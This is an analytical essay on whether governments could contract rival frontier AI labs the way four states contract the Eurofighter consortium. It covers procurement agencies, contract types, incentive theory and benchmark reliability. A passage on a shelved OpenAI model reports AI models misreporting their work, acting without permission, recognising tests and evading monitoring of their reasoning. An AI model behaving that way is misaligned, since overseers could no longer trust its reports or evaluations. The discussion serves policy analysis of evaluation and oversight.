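# Contracting rival frontier AI labs like an aircraft consortium: where the comparison fails and what survives

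## How governments contract an aircraft consortium, and the proposals to contract AI labs

The Eurofighter Typhoon is a combat aircraft that Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom developed together and brought into service between 2003 and 2005. The four governments buy it through an international agency, which contracts with a company that the participating aircraft makers jointly own. Those makers do the work in their own factories and remain independent firms with other products and customers.

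Governments that wanted to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) jointly would face a similar problem. The companies with the necessary skills compete with each other, and governments may want to draw on several of them without merging or nationalising any. The aircraft arrangement is one possible solution, but whether it could work for AI depends on why it works for aircraft.

### The Eurofighter chain

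The programme began in 1983 with France among the partners. According to Aero-Mag's *Time and motion*, France left in 1985 and pursued its own fighter, the Rafale, after disputes over design responsibility and workshare, the part of the work that each country's industry gets. Spain joined the same year. The partners did not yet have a joint company to sign contracts when France left.

The air forces first have to agree on what the aircraft must do. Eurofighter's *The Programme*, the manufacturer's own history, dates the air chiefs' agreement on their requirements to 1994, the year the first two development aircraft flew and five years after work on the prototypes began. So even in this programme, the customers were still settling what they wanted while industry was already building. Such requirements go into a specification, a written statement of what the product must do, which the buyer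 uses to judge delivery.

The NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA) signs contracts with industry on behalf of all four states. It replaced separate Eurofighter and Tornado agencies in 1996, and its staff are officers and civilians on loan from the member governments. Its industry counterpart is Eurofighter GmbH, a joint company formed in 1986, which signed the contract for 620 aircraft on 30 January 1998. A sister company, Eurojet, does the same job for the engines and is owned by Rolls-Royce, MTU Aero Engines, Avio and ITP Aero. NETMA, Eurofighter GmbH and Eurojet all have their offices in Hallbergmoos, Bavaria.

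Eurofighter GmbH had only 416 employees in 2020, while Eurofighter counts more than 100,000 people in the whole supply chain. The company coordinates design, production and upgrades, and the partner firms that own it do most of the rest: BAE Systems in the UK, Leonardo in Italy, and Airbus in Germany and Spain. BAE, for instance, took on the forward fuselage with the cockpit, the small wings near the nose, parts of the rear fuselage and the job of making the electronics work together. Each of the four countries has its own final assembly line. The partner firms therefore own the company that places the orders and also receive those orders as contractors.

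About 400 suppliers sit below them in two tiers. The larger contractors design and assemble the main systems, and they are free to choose which smaller firms make the parts. Aero-Mag gives the example of Tital, a German company that casts aluminium and titanium engine parts up to 1.3 metres across. NETMA does not need to know much about Tital, because responsibility passes down one contract at a time and each buyer deals mainly with the level directly below.

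Europe had used this pattern before. The Tornado, an earlier combat aircraft, came from a joint company called Panavia that British, German and Italian industry set up in 1969. The pattern can also include the United States. MEADS, an air-defence missile system, had its own NATO agency and its own joint contractor, with Washington paying 58% of the cost, Germany 25% and Italy 17%. (Washington decided in 2011 not to buy the finished system, so the precedent is a mixed one.)

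Each country's share of the production work depends on how many aircraft it orders. In the 1998 contract, that share is the country's order divided by the total of 620.

| Country | Aircraft ordered, 1998 | Share of production | Share of Eurofighter GmbH | Present owner of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 232 | 37.42% | 33% | BAE Systems |
| Germany | 180 | 29.03% | 33% | Airbus |
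| Italy | 121 | 19.52% | 21% | Leonardo |
| Spain | 87 | 14.03% | 13% | Airbus |

Ownership of the joint company is split differently, as the table shows. It is close to the split of development work, in which BAE had 33% and the Italian partner 21%, according to Aero-Mag. The most likely reason for the difference is that Germany cut its order between development and production. As the production phase approached, Douglas Barrie reported in Flight International that Germany's workshare would have to change as a result. The UK's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, expected that a large reallocation of tasks would be hard to manage at an acceptable cost without some delay.

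After 1998, the work shares changed much less than the orders did. FlightGlobal reported that the UK went from 232 aircraft to a planned 160, which would have been about 29% of the total if the other three countries had kept their numbers. Yet the British share of the work stayed at 37%. UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds* reports that Luke Pollard, a UK defence minister, confirmed the figure in answers to parliamentary questions and applied it to aircraft that Germany and Italy were expecting to order. Pollard explained that NETMA sets the shares by agreement among the partner nations. The shares were first calculated by dividing each country's order by 620, but since then they have been a political settlement that no partner can reopen alone.

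The four countries also buy only part of their aircraft support jointly. They buy some spares and repairs together, but each has its own support contracts too, and the UK placed one for maintenance with BAE alone, according to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011). *House of Commons Report reignites concerns over Typhoon Project*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, mentions that many support requests go through NETMA in the hope of economies of scale, and that the agency has a reputation for being slow and bureaucratic. British aircraft flew proportionately more than those of the partners and needed more support, so the delays presumably hurt the UK most.

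OCCAR, Europe's other main procurement agency of this kind, manages many weapons programmes for changing groups of states, while NETMA manages two aircraft for a fixed group. In OCCAR's founding convention, its member states also gave up the rule that each country's industry must get as much work from each programme as the country pays for. They aim instead for a rough balance over several programmes and years.

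### Frontier labs and the proposals to contract them

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It makes a model through training runs, which are very large computations that adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The leading labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. Customers send requests, and the lab's computers return answers. A government that contracts a lab could therefore be buying the weights, access to a model that the lab runs, or its researchers' work on a model that does not exist yet.

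*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, comes closest to proposing that governments commission an AI model as they commission an aircraft. MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He proposes that a group of democracies found an intergovernmental organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite body. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms matter to the supply of advanced chips.

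This organisation would contract one or more companies to do the development and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the results, including the models. The companies could buy equity in the organisation and share its profits but would have no vote.

Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders together hold 15%. MacAskill reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, roughly those that refrain from training frontier models, and leaves 23% for later members to buy in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. "Major decisions" need two thirds of the votes, and these include choosing which lab to contract, deploying a model, releasing its weights and handing the intellectual property to a private company.

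Choosing the lab takes two thirds of the vote. The United States has 52%, so it can veto any choice. To get its own choice approved, it needs almost 15 points more, and the other founders together have 15. But equity that companies buy carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and their equity were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, and could choose the lab alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. His draft treaty, in the appendix, omits that requirement.

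MacAskill spends much more effort on restraining the host country and banning frontier training outside the project than on the contract with the labs. To restrain the host, he would split the encrypted weights among the founders and give each founder's leaders shutdown switches for the data centres. The draft treaty's section on management is one sentence long and provides only that the organisation contracts one or more companies to develop AGI. If it contracts two rival companies, somebody has to decide who does what, what counts as delivery and how each company earns its money. The Eurofighter contracts are worth examining mainly because they cover these matters. MacAskill offers the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

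Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also takes a fighter as his model, the American F-35. Lockheed Martin leads that project, and firms from the participating countries work under it as subcontractors. Partner states are divided into three tiers, which differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their firms can bid for work and how soon they get their aircraft. Belfield proposes a similar partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. It would begin with a pilot project that builds a large computing cluster and trains one model. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would pay for larger projects, and private developers might eventually join because the newest chips would go to the partnership first.

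Belfield prefers contracting the companies to taking them over for practical reasons. Buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expropriation would meet strong legal and political resistance. The government would also want the companies' willing help, which Belfield thinks it will get only if they can profit. He is blunter than MacAskill about voting. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and concludes that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide, while allies and companies would be free to object and, as a last resort, to leave. He rates an allied project as safer and more legitimate than a purely corporate or purely American one, but as the least feasible of the three. He also concedes that the F-35 has become notorious for running over budget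 and behind schedule.

There is a case for appointing a lead contractor. The British auditors whom Barrie cites wanted one company to lead future European programmes, and there was talk of British Aerospace taking over Eurofighter itself. Among AI labs, this would mean that Anthropic worked as a subcontractor to OpenAI, or the other way round, and neither company is likely to accept that easily. A company owned jointly by the labs would avoid the need to choose a lead lab.

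*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more modest kind of contract. Its "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be an international partnership of governments and companies that could buy access to AI technology from frontier labs, or pay them to develop what poorer countries need and the market does not supply. Two of the paper's precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War, concern the control of dangerous technology. The precedents for the partnership itself come from public health. They are the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries, sometimes committing to buy a vaccine before it exists. Such a buyer can deal with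 each lab separately, so the labs would not have to cooperate with one another. That makes the Collaborative easier to set up than a consortium, but the proposal therefore offers little help with the problem of rivals working on one product. Ho and colleagues do not fix voting shares, and they worry more about how to share the benefits of a powerful general-purpose system widely without spreading its dangerous uses.

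*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a consortium for countries that have no leading lab, among them Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain and the UK. Each country would nominate a national entity, which might be a private company such as Mistral in France or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. These entities would combine into a "Public AI Company" to train models together, share computing power and sell under a common brand, and each would then adapt and run the models in its own country. Tan and colleagues want to begin with very few labs. They rule out permanent national quotas for contributions and leave the legal form open, from a merger to a loose federation. The plan treats the big American labs as competitors and does not propose that governments contract them.

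The title can mislead a reader who comes to it from fighters. Airbus and Eurofighter are both European aircraft consortia, and Airbus today owns 46% of Eurofighter GmbH, but the two have always done business differently. French and German firms founded the Airbus consortium in 1970, with British and Spanish firms joining later, in order to sell airliners against American manufacturers. Governments supported it with money and with commitments to buy, but it had to find customers in a commercial market. Eurofighter supplies governments, which decide what they want and pay for it. Its export customers, among them Austria and four Gulf states, are governments too. An AI project on Airbus lines would be a new competitor with public money behind it, while one on Eurofighter lines would be a purchase, in which states say what they want and existing labs work to a contract. (MacAskill mentions an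 "Airbus for AGI" as well. In his note it is something that other democracies could threaten to build if the United States shut them out.)

Even for airliners, Tan and colleagues do not think the comparison is exact, and they devote an appendix to how the aerospace industry of the 1960s resembles AI and where it differs. The likenesses are a market in very few hands, an enormous cost of entry (Boeing's 747 programme cost one to two billion dollars at the time) and strategic importance to governments. The differences concern what the companies sell, to whom and how quickly:

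- Aircraft makers sold durable machines under large contracts, while AI companies mostly sell metered or subscription access to a service that keeps changing.
- Airlines and armed forces were few and stable customers, whereas AI products have hundreds of millions of users.
- A new aircraft took decades, and AI companies bring out new models every quarter.
- A newcomer in 1965 could not copy a Boeing 707, but some developers publish their model weights for anyone to take.

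Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will find it harder, though not impossible, to coordinate the scattered demand for AI than the demand for aircraft, and that industrial policy will have to rely on the supply side (computing power, talent and models). They still suggest that states commit in advance to using the new company's models in public services. Most of these contrasts are even sharper for the Eurofighter, because its customers are all governments and it took twenty years to get from the first joint project to the first squadrons. An agency with NETMA's reputation for slowness could manage on that timetable. But AI labs release a new model every few months, so an agency that worked the same way would be negotiating over products the labs had already replaced.

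None of the four proposals uses the NETMA form, in which one agency signs for the states and one company, jointly owned by competitors, signs for industry. MacAskill proposes an international organisation that signs contracts, but no joint company of labs. Belfield replaces the joint company with a lead contractor under the US government. Tan and colleagues propose a joint enterprise but no agency to commission its work, and the Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues buys from labs individually. Somebody may have proposed the full arrangement elsewhere, since these four are the closest matches, not a complete list.

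### A test for what carries over

An arrangement like Eurofighter's combines separate mechanisms, and some could work for AI models even if others fail. A mechanism carries over only if the condition that makes it work for aircraft also holds for AI, or if something else can replace that condition.

Production work on aircraft can be divided by orders because states order aircraft in whole numbers. A state that orders 232 of 620 aircraft, for example, gets 37.42% of the work. A model's weights are a single file that costs almost nothing to copy, so there are no orders to count. States could instead divide the work by how much money each pays in, as the MEADS partners did for development, provided that the work itself can be divided.

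Four differences between fighters and frontier AI decide most of the other cases:

- A fighter has a specification that the buyer can check at delivery, while a lab that starts a training run is doing research whose result nobody can fully describe beforehand.
- A few governments buy fighters, whereas frontier labs sell to a mass market that would still be there if the governments walked away.
- A fighter is very hard to copy, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at once and run the model on suitable hardware.
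- Aircraft makers meet as rivals in occasional competitions for large orders, and AI labs compete every day with products much like the one they would be building together.

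## A specified aircraft and open-ended AI research

A fighter is a specified product, meaning that the buyer and the supplier can write down before work starts what the aircraft must do, how they will check it and what the buyer will pay. The requirements include its range, take-off distance and the weapons it must carry. In an acceptance test, pilots fly the aircraft and engineers measure whether it meets the figures in the contract. The result decides whether the buyer has to take the aircraft and pay for it.

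A company can estimate its costs and set a price if it knows what it must build and how the buyer will judge it. Without that knowledge, it will either refuse to name a price or name a very high one. A frontier lab starting a training run is closer to this second situation, because it knows roughly how much computation it will pay for but not what that computation will produce.

How much trouble this causes depends on the type of contract, because the types differ in who pays for surprises.

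### Fixed prices, repaid costs and shared overruns

A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the supplier keeps any saving and bears any overrun. A cost-reimbursement contract repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee, so the buyer bears any overrun. The fee is normally a fixed amount. If it were a percentage of the costs, the supplier would earn more by spending more, and US law bars federal agencies from signing such contracts.

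An incentive-fee contract splits savings and overruns between the buyer and the supplier. The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), include a version in which the supplier can lose money. Under FAR's *16.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts* (2026), the parties negotiate a target cost, a target profit, a formula for adjusting that profit and a ceiling on the price. When the work is complete, they settle the final cost and apply the formula.

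Suppose the target cost is 1,000 and the target profit 80, in millions of euros, and the buyer and supplier share any overrun equally. If the work costs 1,300, the supplier's half of the 300 overrun is 150. Its profit is then 80 − 150 = −70, and the buyer pays 1,300 − 70 = 1,230. (This assumes a ceiling of at least 1,230. With a ceiling of 1,200, the supplier would lose 100.) The table compares the three types of contract for this project, first with a saving of 100 and then with the overrun of 300.

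| Contract | Buyer pays if the cost is 900 | Supplier's profit | Buyer pays if the cost is 1,300 | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1,080 | 1,080 | 180 | 1,080 | −220 |
| Incentive fee, equal shares | 1,030 | 130 | 1,230 | −70 |
| Costs repaid plus a fee of 80 | 980 | 80 | 1,380 | 80 |

Suppose the supplier can show that 200 of the overrun came from a requirement the buyer changed halfway through. The parties raise the target cost to 1,200 and leave the target profit at 80. The overrun is now 100, the supplier's half is 50, and its profit is 30. The work and its cost are the same as before, but the buyer pays 1,330 instead of 1,230. If the supplier could attribute the whole 300 to the buyer's changes, it would earn its full 80 and the buyer would pay 1,380, the same as if the buyer had agreed from the start to repay all costs plus a fixed profit of 80.

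In this example the supplier gains 50 cents from every euro it saves and from every euro of overrun it can blame on the buyer, so it has about as much reason to argue over blame as to cut costs. Under a fixed price, it gains a full euro for each euro of overrun it can blame on the buyer, which gives it even more reason to argue. The ceiling gives the buyer only limited protection because FAR allows other contract clauses to adjust it, most obviously a clause on changed requirements.

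The sharing formula works as long as both sides can tell a changed requirement from a badly run job. With an aircraft, they can check the specification. If the buyer asks for a heavier bomb load than it lists, that is a change. But a contract with a lab might ask for "a model that can assist government scientists". The buyer could then claim that almost any later request was part of the original requirement, and the lab could claim it was a change.

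FAR also limits when buyers may use this kind of contract. The supplier's accounts must be good enough to settle the final cost, and the parties must have enough cost information at the outset to set firm targets. A lab could probably estimate the cost of the chips and electricity for a single training run. The research before the run, the failed attempts, and the months of adjustment afterwards would be much harder to estimate, especially if the lab were also using the same people and chips for its commercial models.

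### Why changeable work favours repaying costs

Economists call a contract incomplete if it cannot specify what should happen in every case that matters. All large contracts are incomplete to some degree. Starting from private construction, Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, worked out how this affects the choice between a fixed price and "cost-plus", their term for cost reimbursement. In their model, the buyer first decides how much to spend on the design. A fuller design costs more but makes later changes less likely to be needed. The buyer also decides how strongly to reward the supplier for keeping costs down.

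A fixed price gives the supplier a strong reason to economise. But when a change becomes necessary, the supplier knows better than the buyer what it will cost and wants to protect the agreed price. The two sides haggle, and some worthwhile changes are made late or never. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer asks for the change and pays for it. The supplier then has little reason to economise, but the two sides have less to dispute.

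Suppose a fixed price leads the supplier to save 60 on a project of 1,000, and each renegotiation costs the two sides 40 in delay, legal work and abandoned improvements. With one change, the fixed price is better than cost-plus by 20; with five, it is worse by 140. The buyer could avoid some changes by paying for a fuller design. That is cheap for a simple project, but for a complicated one it may cost more than it saves, and the buyer then does better to leave the design unfinished and reimburse the supplier's costs. This is why Bajari and Tadelis find that cost-plus suits more complex projects.

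An earlier draft, Bajari and Tadelis (1999), adds that cost-plus contracts are preferable when finishing sooner is worth more. That condition fits AI well because a frontier model is worth most in the months before a rival releases a better one, and a dispute over a change order could easily use up those months.

There is some evidence that renegotiation matters even for routine work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) studies highway repairs, where buyers often change the contract after awarding it to the lowest bidder, and estimates that the cost of renegotiating significantly affects the bids. The buyer therefore pays for some of the expected disputes in advance, through higher prices. If contractors do this for road repairs, labs bidding to build a frontier model would presumably add much larger margins.

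Choosing the lab by competitive bidding would not help much either. In *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis studied private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Their analysis suggests that auctions may do badly when the project is complex, the design is incomplete and there are few bidders. A contract for a frontier model would have all three problems. They also note that an auction can stop the buyer from using the contractor's expertise during the design stage. In AI, the labs have most of that expertise, so a procurement agency would want to talk to them before writing its requirements.

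I would be cautious about generalising from the building trade. Owners who change a floor plan can still recognise a finished building, and the theory is mainly about the cost of getting from one known design to another. But the direction of the argument should hold for AI too, because a training project has more changes and a less complete design.

The argument also weakens the case for contracting labs instead of absorbing them. A government that repays a lab's costs has to audit its use of chips and staff and approve changes of direction, which is a good part of the work of running a lab. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, the working-paper version, applies the same model to the choice between buying something and making it in-house. The less the parties can settle in advance, the weaker the case for an arm's-length contract.

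### Paying for the part that can be measured

Reimbursing a lab's costs determines who bears the expense, but not where the lab directs its effort. The buyer could add a bonus for results, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why that can backfire when the buyer can measure only some of a supplier's tasks. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for the measured work draws effort away from the rest.

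In the simplest version there are two tasks, and the buyer can measure only the first. If the supplier does not mind risk, the best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction in brackets, which comes from the supplier's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the supplier drops for each unit of measured work it adds.

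Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 10 to the buyer, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 15, and the supplier drops half a unit of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured work is worth 20, the best bonus is zero, and the buyer should pay a flat sum even if it can measure the first task perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers often pay such fixed wages when good measures of output exist. Their result holds only if the supplier will do some useful work without a bonus. Labs probably will, since their staff and other customers care about the work.

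A contract for a model could pay for scores on coding, mathematics or scientific questions, but it could only partly specify safety and usefulness. An agency can check whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests, but the list will not contain every dangerous request. It can time how quickly civil servants finish ten sample tasks with the model's help, but it wants the model for thousands of tasks it has not thought of yet. A lab that earns a bonus for its coding score has reason to move researchers and chips to coding, most obviously from safety tests that the contract does not require.

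Even the scores would make poor contract terms. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A 30% target would have looked reckless then, since it required a sixtyfold improvement. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The target would have become too easy before an international agency could have finished negotiating it.

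A second problem in the same announcement is that the score depended on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the 62.7% for the foundation's standard test software, which is the same for every company's model. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. If the contract had required 90% and not specified the test set-up, OpenAI would have claimed full payment and the buyer would have claimed a failed delivery, each with a published result as support.

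SWE-bench Verified, which gives models real software problems and runs test code to check their solutions, has different faults. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which can raise their scores even as the faulty tests lower them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, after it had been a standard measure of coding ability for two years.

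An agency could avoid some of this by keeping its tests secret and having an independent body write new ones shortly before delivery, which would make it harder to train a model for them. The contract would specify who writes the tests and under what rules, but not the questions. The lab would then be agreeing to pass tests that nobody had written yet, and it would charge for that risk.

The buyer could also base a bonus on its own judgement of the work. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews research on subjective assessments of performance and on what he calls "get what you pay for" problems. A panel of experts could work with the model for a month and then decide how much of a bonus the lab deserves. This would catch some of what a benchmark misses. But no court can easily check such a judgement, so the lab has to trust the buyer to pay when the work is good.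 It is easier to trust a single buyer with a long record than an agency of several governments, some of which might prefer a different country's lab to win the next contract.

### A model that its buyer should refuse

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had finished. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that it had got worse in two respects. It did not always tell users accurately what it had or had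 not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

If governments had ordered this model under a contract with capability targets and payment on delivery, it would probably have met the targets. OpenAI would then have been paid only if it delivered the model, and the governments would have had to accept delivery of a model that its own maker did not trust. With a fighter, both parties usually want delivery, so paying for it gives the supplier the right incentive. Here it would have given OpenAI the wrong one, unless the contract also provided for paying a lab that stops.

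The agency could respond by adding safety to the acceptance test. OpenAI evidently had measurements of both faults, since it could compare the model with its predecessor. But Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stays strictly within its instructions tends to give up when it meets an obstacle, which OpenAI calls laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. If a contract limited only how often a model oversteps its instructions, a lab could pass with one that gives up at the first difficulty. If the agency also limited how often the model gives up, the lab would adjust the model until it just met both limits. This resembles the Holmström and Milgrom problem, except that two habits of the model compete instead of two uses of the staff's time.

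OpenAI's own standard was not a simple number either. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, gives the company's explanation for shelving the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, fifty days later. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's safety tests from the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

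That fault is similar to the first one in GPT-6.1 Astra but milder, and OpenAI released the model with the milder fault anyway. It may have had good reasons, such as the difference being small. But a contract requiring "no worse than the previous model on any safety test" would have rejected both models, and one based only on capability would have accepted both. It is hard to see how anyone could have written a contract a year earlier that captured OpenAI's judgement in rejecting one and accepting the other.

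The system card also gives reason to doubt the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, which is one way to catch hidden misbehaviour. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The second claim goes further than the evidence he quotes. Still, an acceptance test is useful only if the product behaves in the test as it does in service. A fighter aircraft has no way to detect that a flight is a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests, and regulators took years to find out. An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

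Fifty days is also a very short wait for a replacement. If governments rejected a fighter design after it badly failed its acceptance test, their air forces might wait a decade for another. A lab that discards a model can often have the next one ready within months. Refusing a delivery therefore causes much less delay in AI than in aerospace, provided that the lab can survive the missed payment.

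### Were fighters ever fully specified?

Readers who have followed a European fighter programme may object that real aircraft are not specified as neatly as my comparison with AI assumes. The Eurofighter's makers began building before the air chiefs had agreed on their requirements, and the aircraft entered service years late. The National Audit Office reported in *Management of the Typhoon Project* that the UK was paying about 75% more for each aircraft than it had expected, partly because it was buying fewer of them.

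The aircraft's purpose also changed, so its specification was not strictly settled. The auditors report that the UK's Ministry of Defence decided in 2004 to retire its Jaguar ground-attack aircraft early, and spent £119 million on giving the first Typhoons a ground-attack capability to fill the gap. The upgrade was ready in 2008. The following year the ministry retired some of its air-defence Tornados early too, and moved the Typhoons back towards air defence. It did not expect the Typhoon to reach its full potential in ground attack until 2018.

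The A400M, a military transport aircraft, shows that governments can end up paying more than a fixed price. In 2003 OCCAR signed a contract with Airbus's military arm to buy 180 of them for seven countries at a fixed price of about €20 billion. The engines and other systems proved harder to develop than the company had assumed, and the first flight slipped to December 2009. The governments could have held Airbus to its price and risked losing the aircraft, but in 2010 they agreed to pay €2 billion more and to provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of later export sales.

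These problems are serious, but most of them concern cost and time. Although nobody knew when the Typhoon would arrive or what it would cost, it was much clearer that it would be a fast, agile, two-engined fighter with a certain range and list of weapons. When the UK wanted it to attack ground targets, the ministry could describe the new requirement, price it and order an upgrade. Test flights did not reveal an unplanned role, such as hunting submarines. A sharing formula like the one in the example is designed for uncertainty about cost and doesn't help with uncertainty about what the product will do.

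In a large training run, these uncertainties are roughly reversed. A lab can get a fair estimate of the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the price. It can even predict one measure of quality. OpenAI (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, says it forecast GPT-4's final loss, roughly how badly the model predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But a promise about loss is of little use to a government, which wants to know whether the model can find flaws in a power station's software and whether it will stop when told to. Labs still learn much of this by testing the finished model, which is how OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Neither finding surprised Mowshowitz, so the general direction may be predictable even when the details are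 not.

The objection is partly right. The difference between a fighter and a frontier model is one of degree, and it could shrink. If labs learned to forecast particular abilities from small trial runs as well as they forecast loss, a model would become more like an aircraft and its makers could offer firmer promises. The Typhoon upgrades also suggest that an AI agency could sensibly order improvements in small steps, each with its own requirement, when it knows what the existing model can do. But the first model of a new generation, which governments would most want to build together, has no existing version to start from.

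### Contracts for research

Governments already buy work whose result they cannot specify. US rules for cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts allow two forms. In the completion form, the contract sets a goal, and the contractor normally has to deliver a finished product, such as a final report, to earn the whole fee. In the term form, the contractor earns the fee by providing a stated amount of effort over a stated period. An agency could use the term form to hire 200 researchers and a set amount of computing power from a lab for 18 months without specifying what they would produce.

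A contract that pays for effort does not guarantee results. A lab could assign its second-best researchers to the government's work and keep its best on commercial products, and the timesheets would look the same. An agency could name the key people in the contract, as research funders often do, and inspect the work in progress, but it would still depend a good deal on the lab's goodwill.

Milestones give the buyer more control. The agency might pay a first instalment when the lab has completed a series of small trial runs and forecast the results of the big one, a second when the big run is complete, and a third when outside testers have had the model for two months. Tying the third payment to a good result would give the lab the same reason as before to play down problems. If the payment instead depends on completing the tests and handing over the results, the lab earns the same amount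 whether or not the model is found to be unsafe. The governments can then decide separately whether to use the model, as Washington's decision on MEADS showed defence ministries already do.

Milestones can also lose their value in a few months, for the same reason that benchmarks do. A lab may find halfway through that a different training method works better, and then complete the agreed trial runs only to get paid. So the parties need a quick way to rewrite the later stages. A related American contract type builds in one such revision. *PGI 216.403-2 Fixed-price incentive (successive targets) contracts*, part of the DFARS PGI guidance for defence buyers, describes a formula that the parties agree at the start and later use to set a firm profit target, because they did not have enough cost information to set one earlier. A training project could similarly have loose targets until the trial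 runs are complete and firmer ones afterwards. This would bring the cost under control, though the buyer would still be guessing at what the model could do.

All of these arrangements are harder for the agency to manage than a fighter contract. NETMA can draw on governments that have operated combat aircraft for generations, and it can check a delivery against a specification. An agency that paid a lab by milestones would need people who could interpret the results of a trial run and judge whether the lab should continue, and most people with those skills work for the labs.

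## Dividing the work between partner firms

An agency that hires several labs to build one model has to decide which lab does what. The Eurofighter's makers divide the aircraft by its parts. Airbus makes the centre fuselage in Germany and the right wing in Spain, while Leonardo makes the left wing in Italy (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021, *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*). Labs could divide the work on a model similarly only if its development also separates into pieces that one firm can finish alone.

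### Why an aircraft comes apart

Engineers document the interface between two parts of an aircraft in drawings and figures. For a wing, these cover the position of the bolts, the loads that pass into the fuselage, and the connections for fuel, power and control signals. As long as the finished wing matches the documents, a Spanish factory can change how it makes the wing without telling anyone, and it doesn't need to know how a German one makes the fuselage. Engineers can also bend the wing on a test rig before assembling the aircraft, and if it breaks under too small a load, they know which firm has to fix it.

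Work on the engine is divided in the same way. PwC Strategy&'s *Eurofighter industrial and economic assessment* (2024) lists one share for the compressors, one for the combustion chamber and high-pressure turbine, one for the low-pressure turbine and afterburner, and one for the nozzle. The interfaces are reliable enough that, according to Aero-Mag, Eurofighter GmbH has no central hub for collecting parts. Suppliers send them to the main contractors, who pass them on to the four assembly lines.

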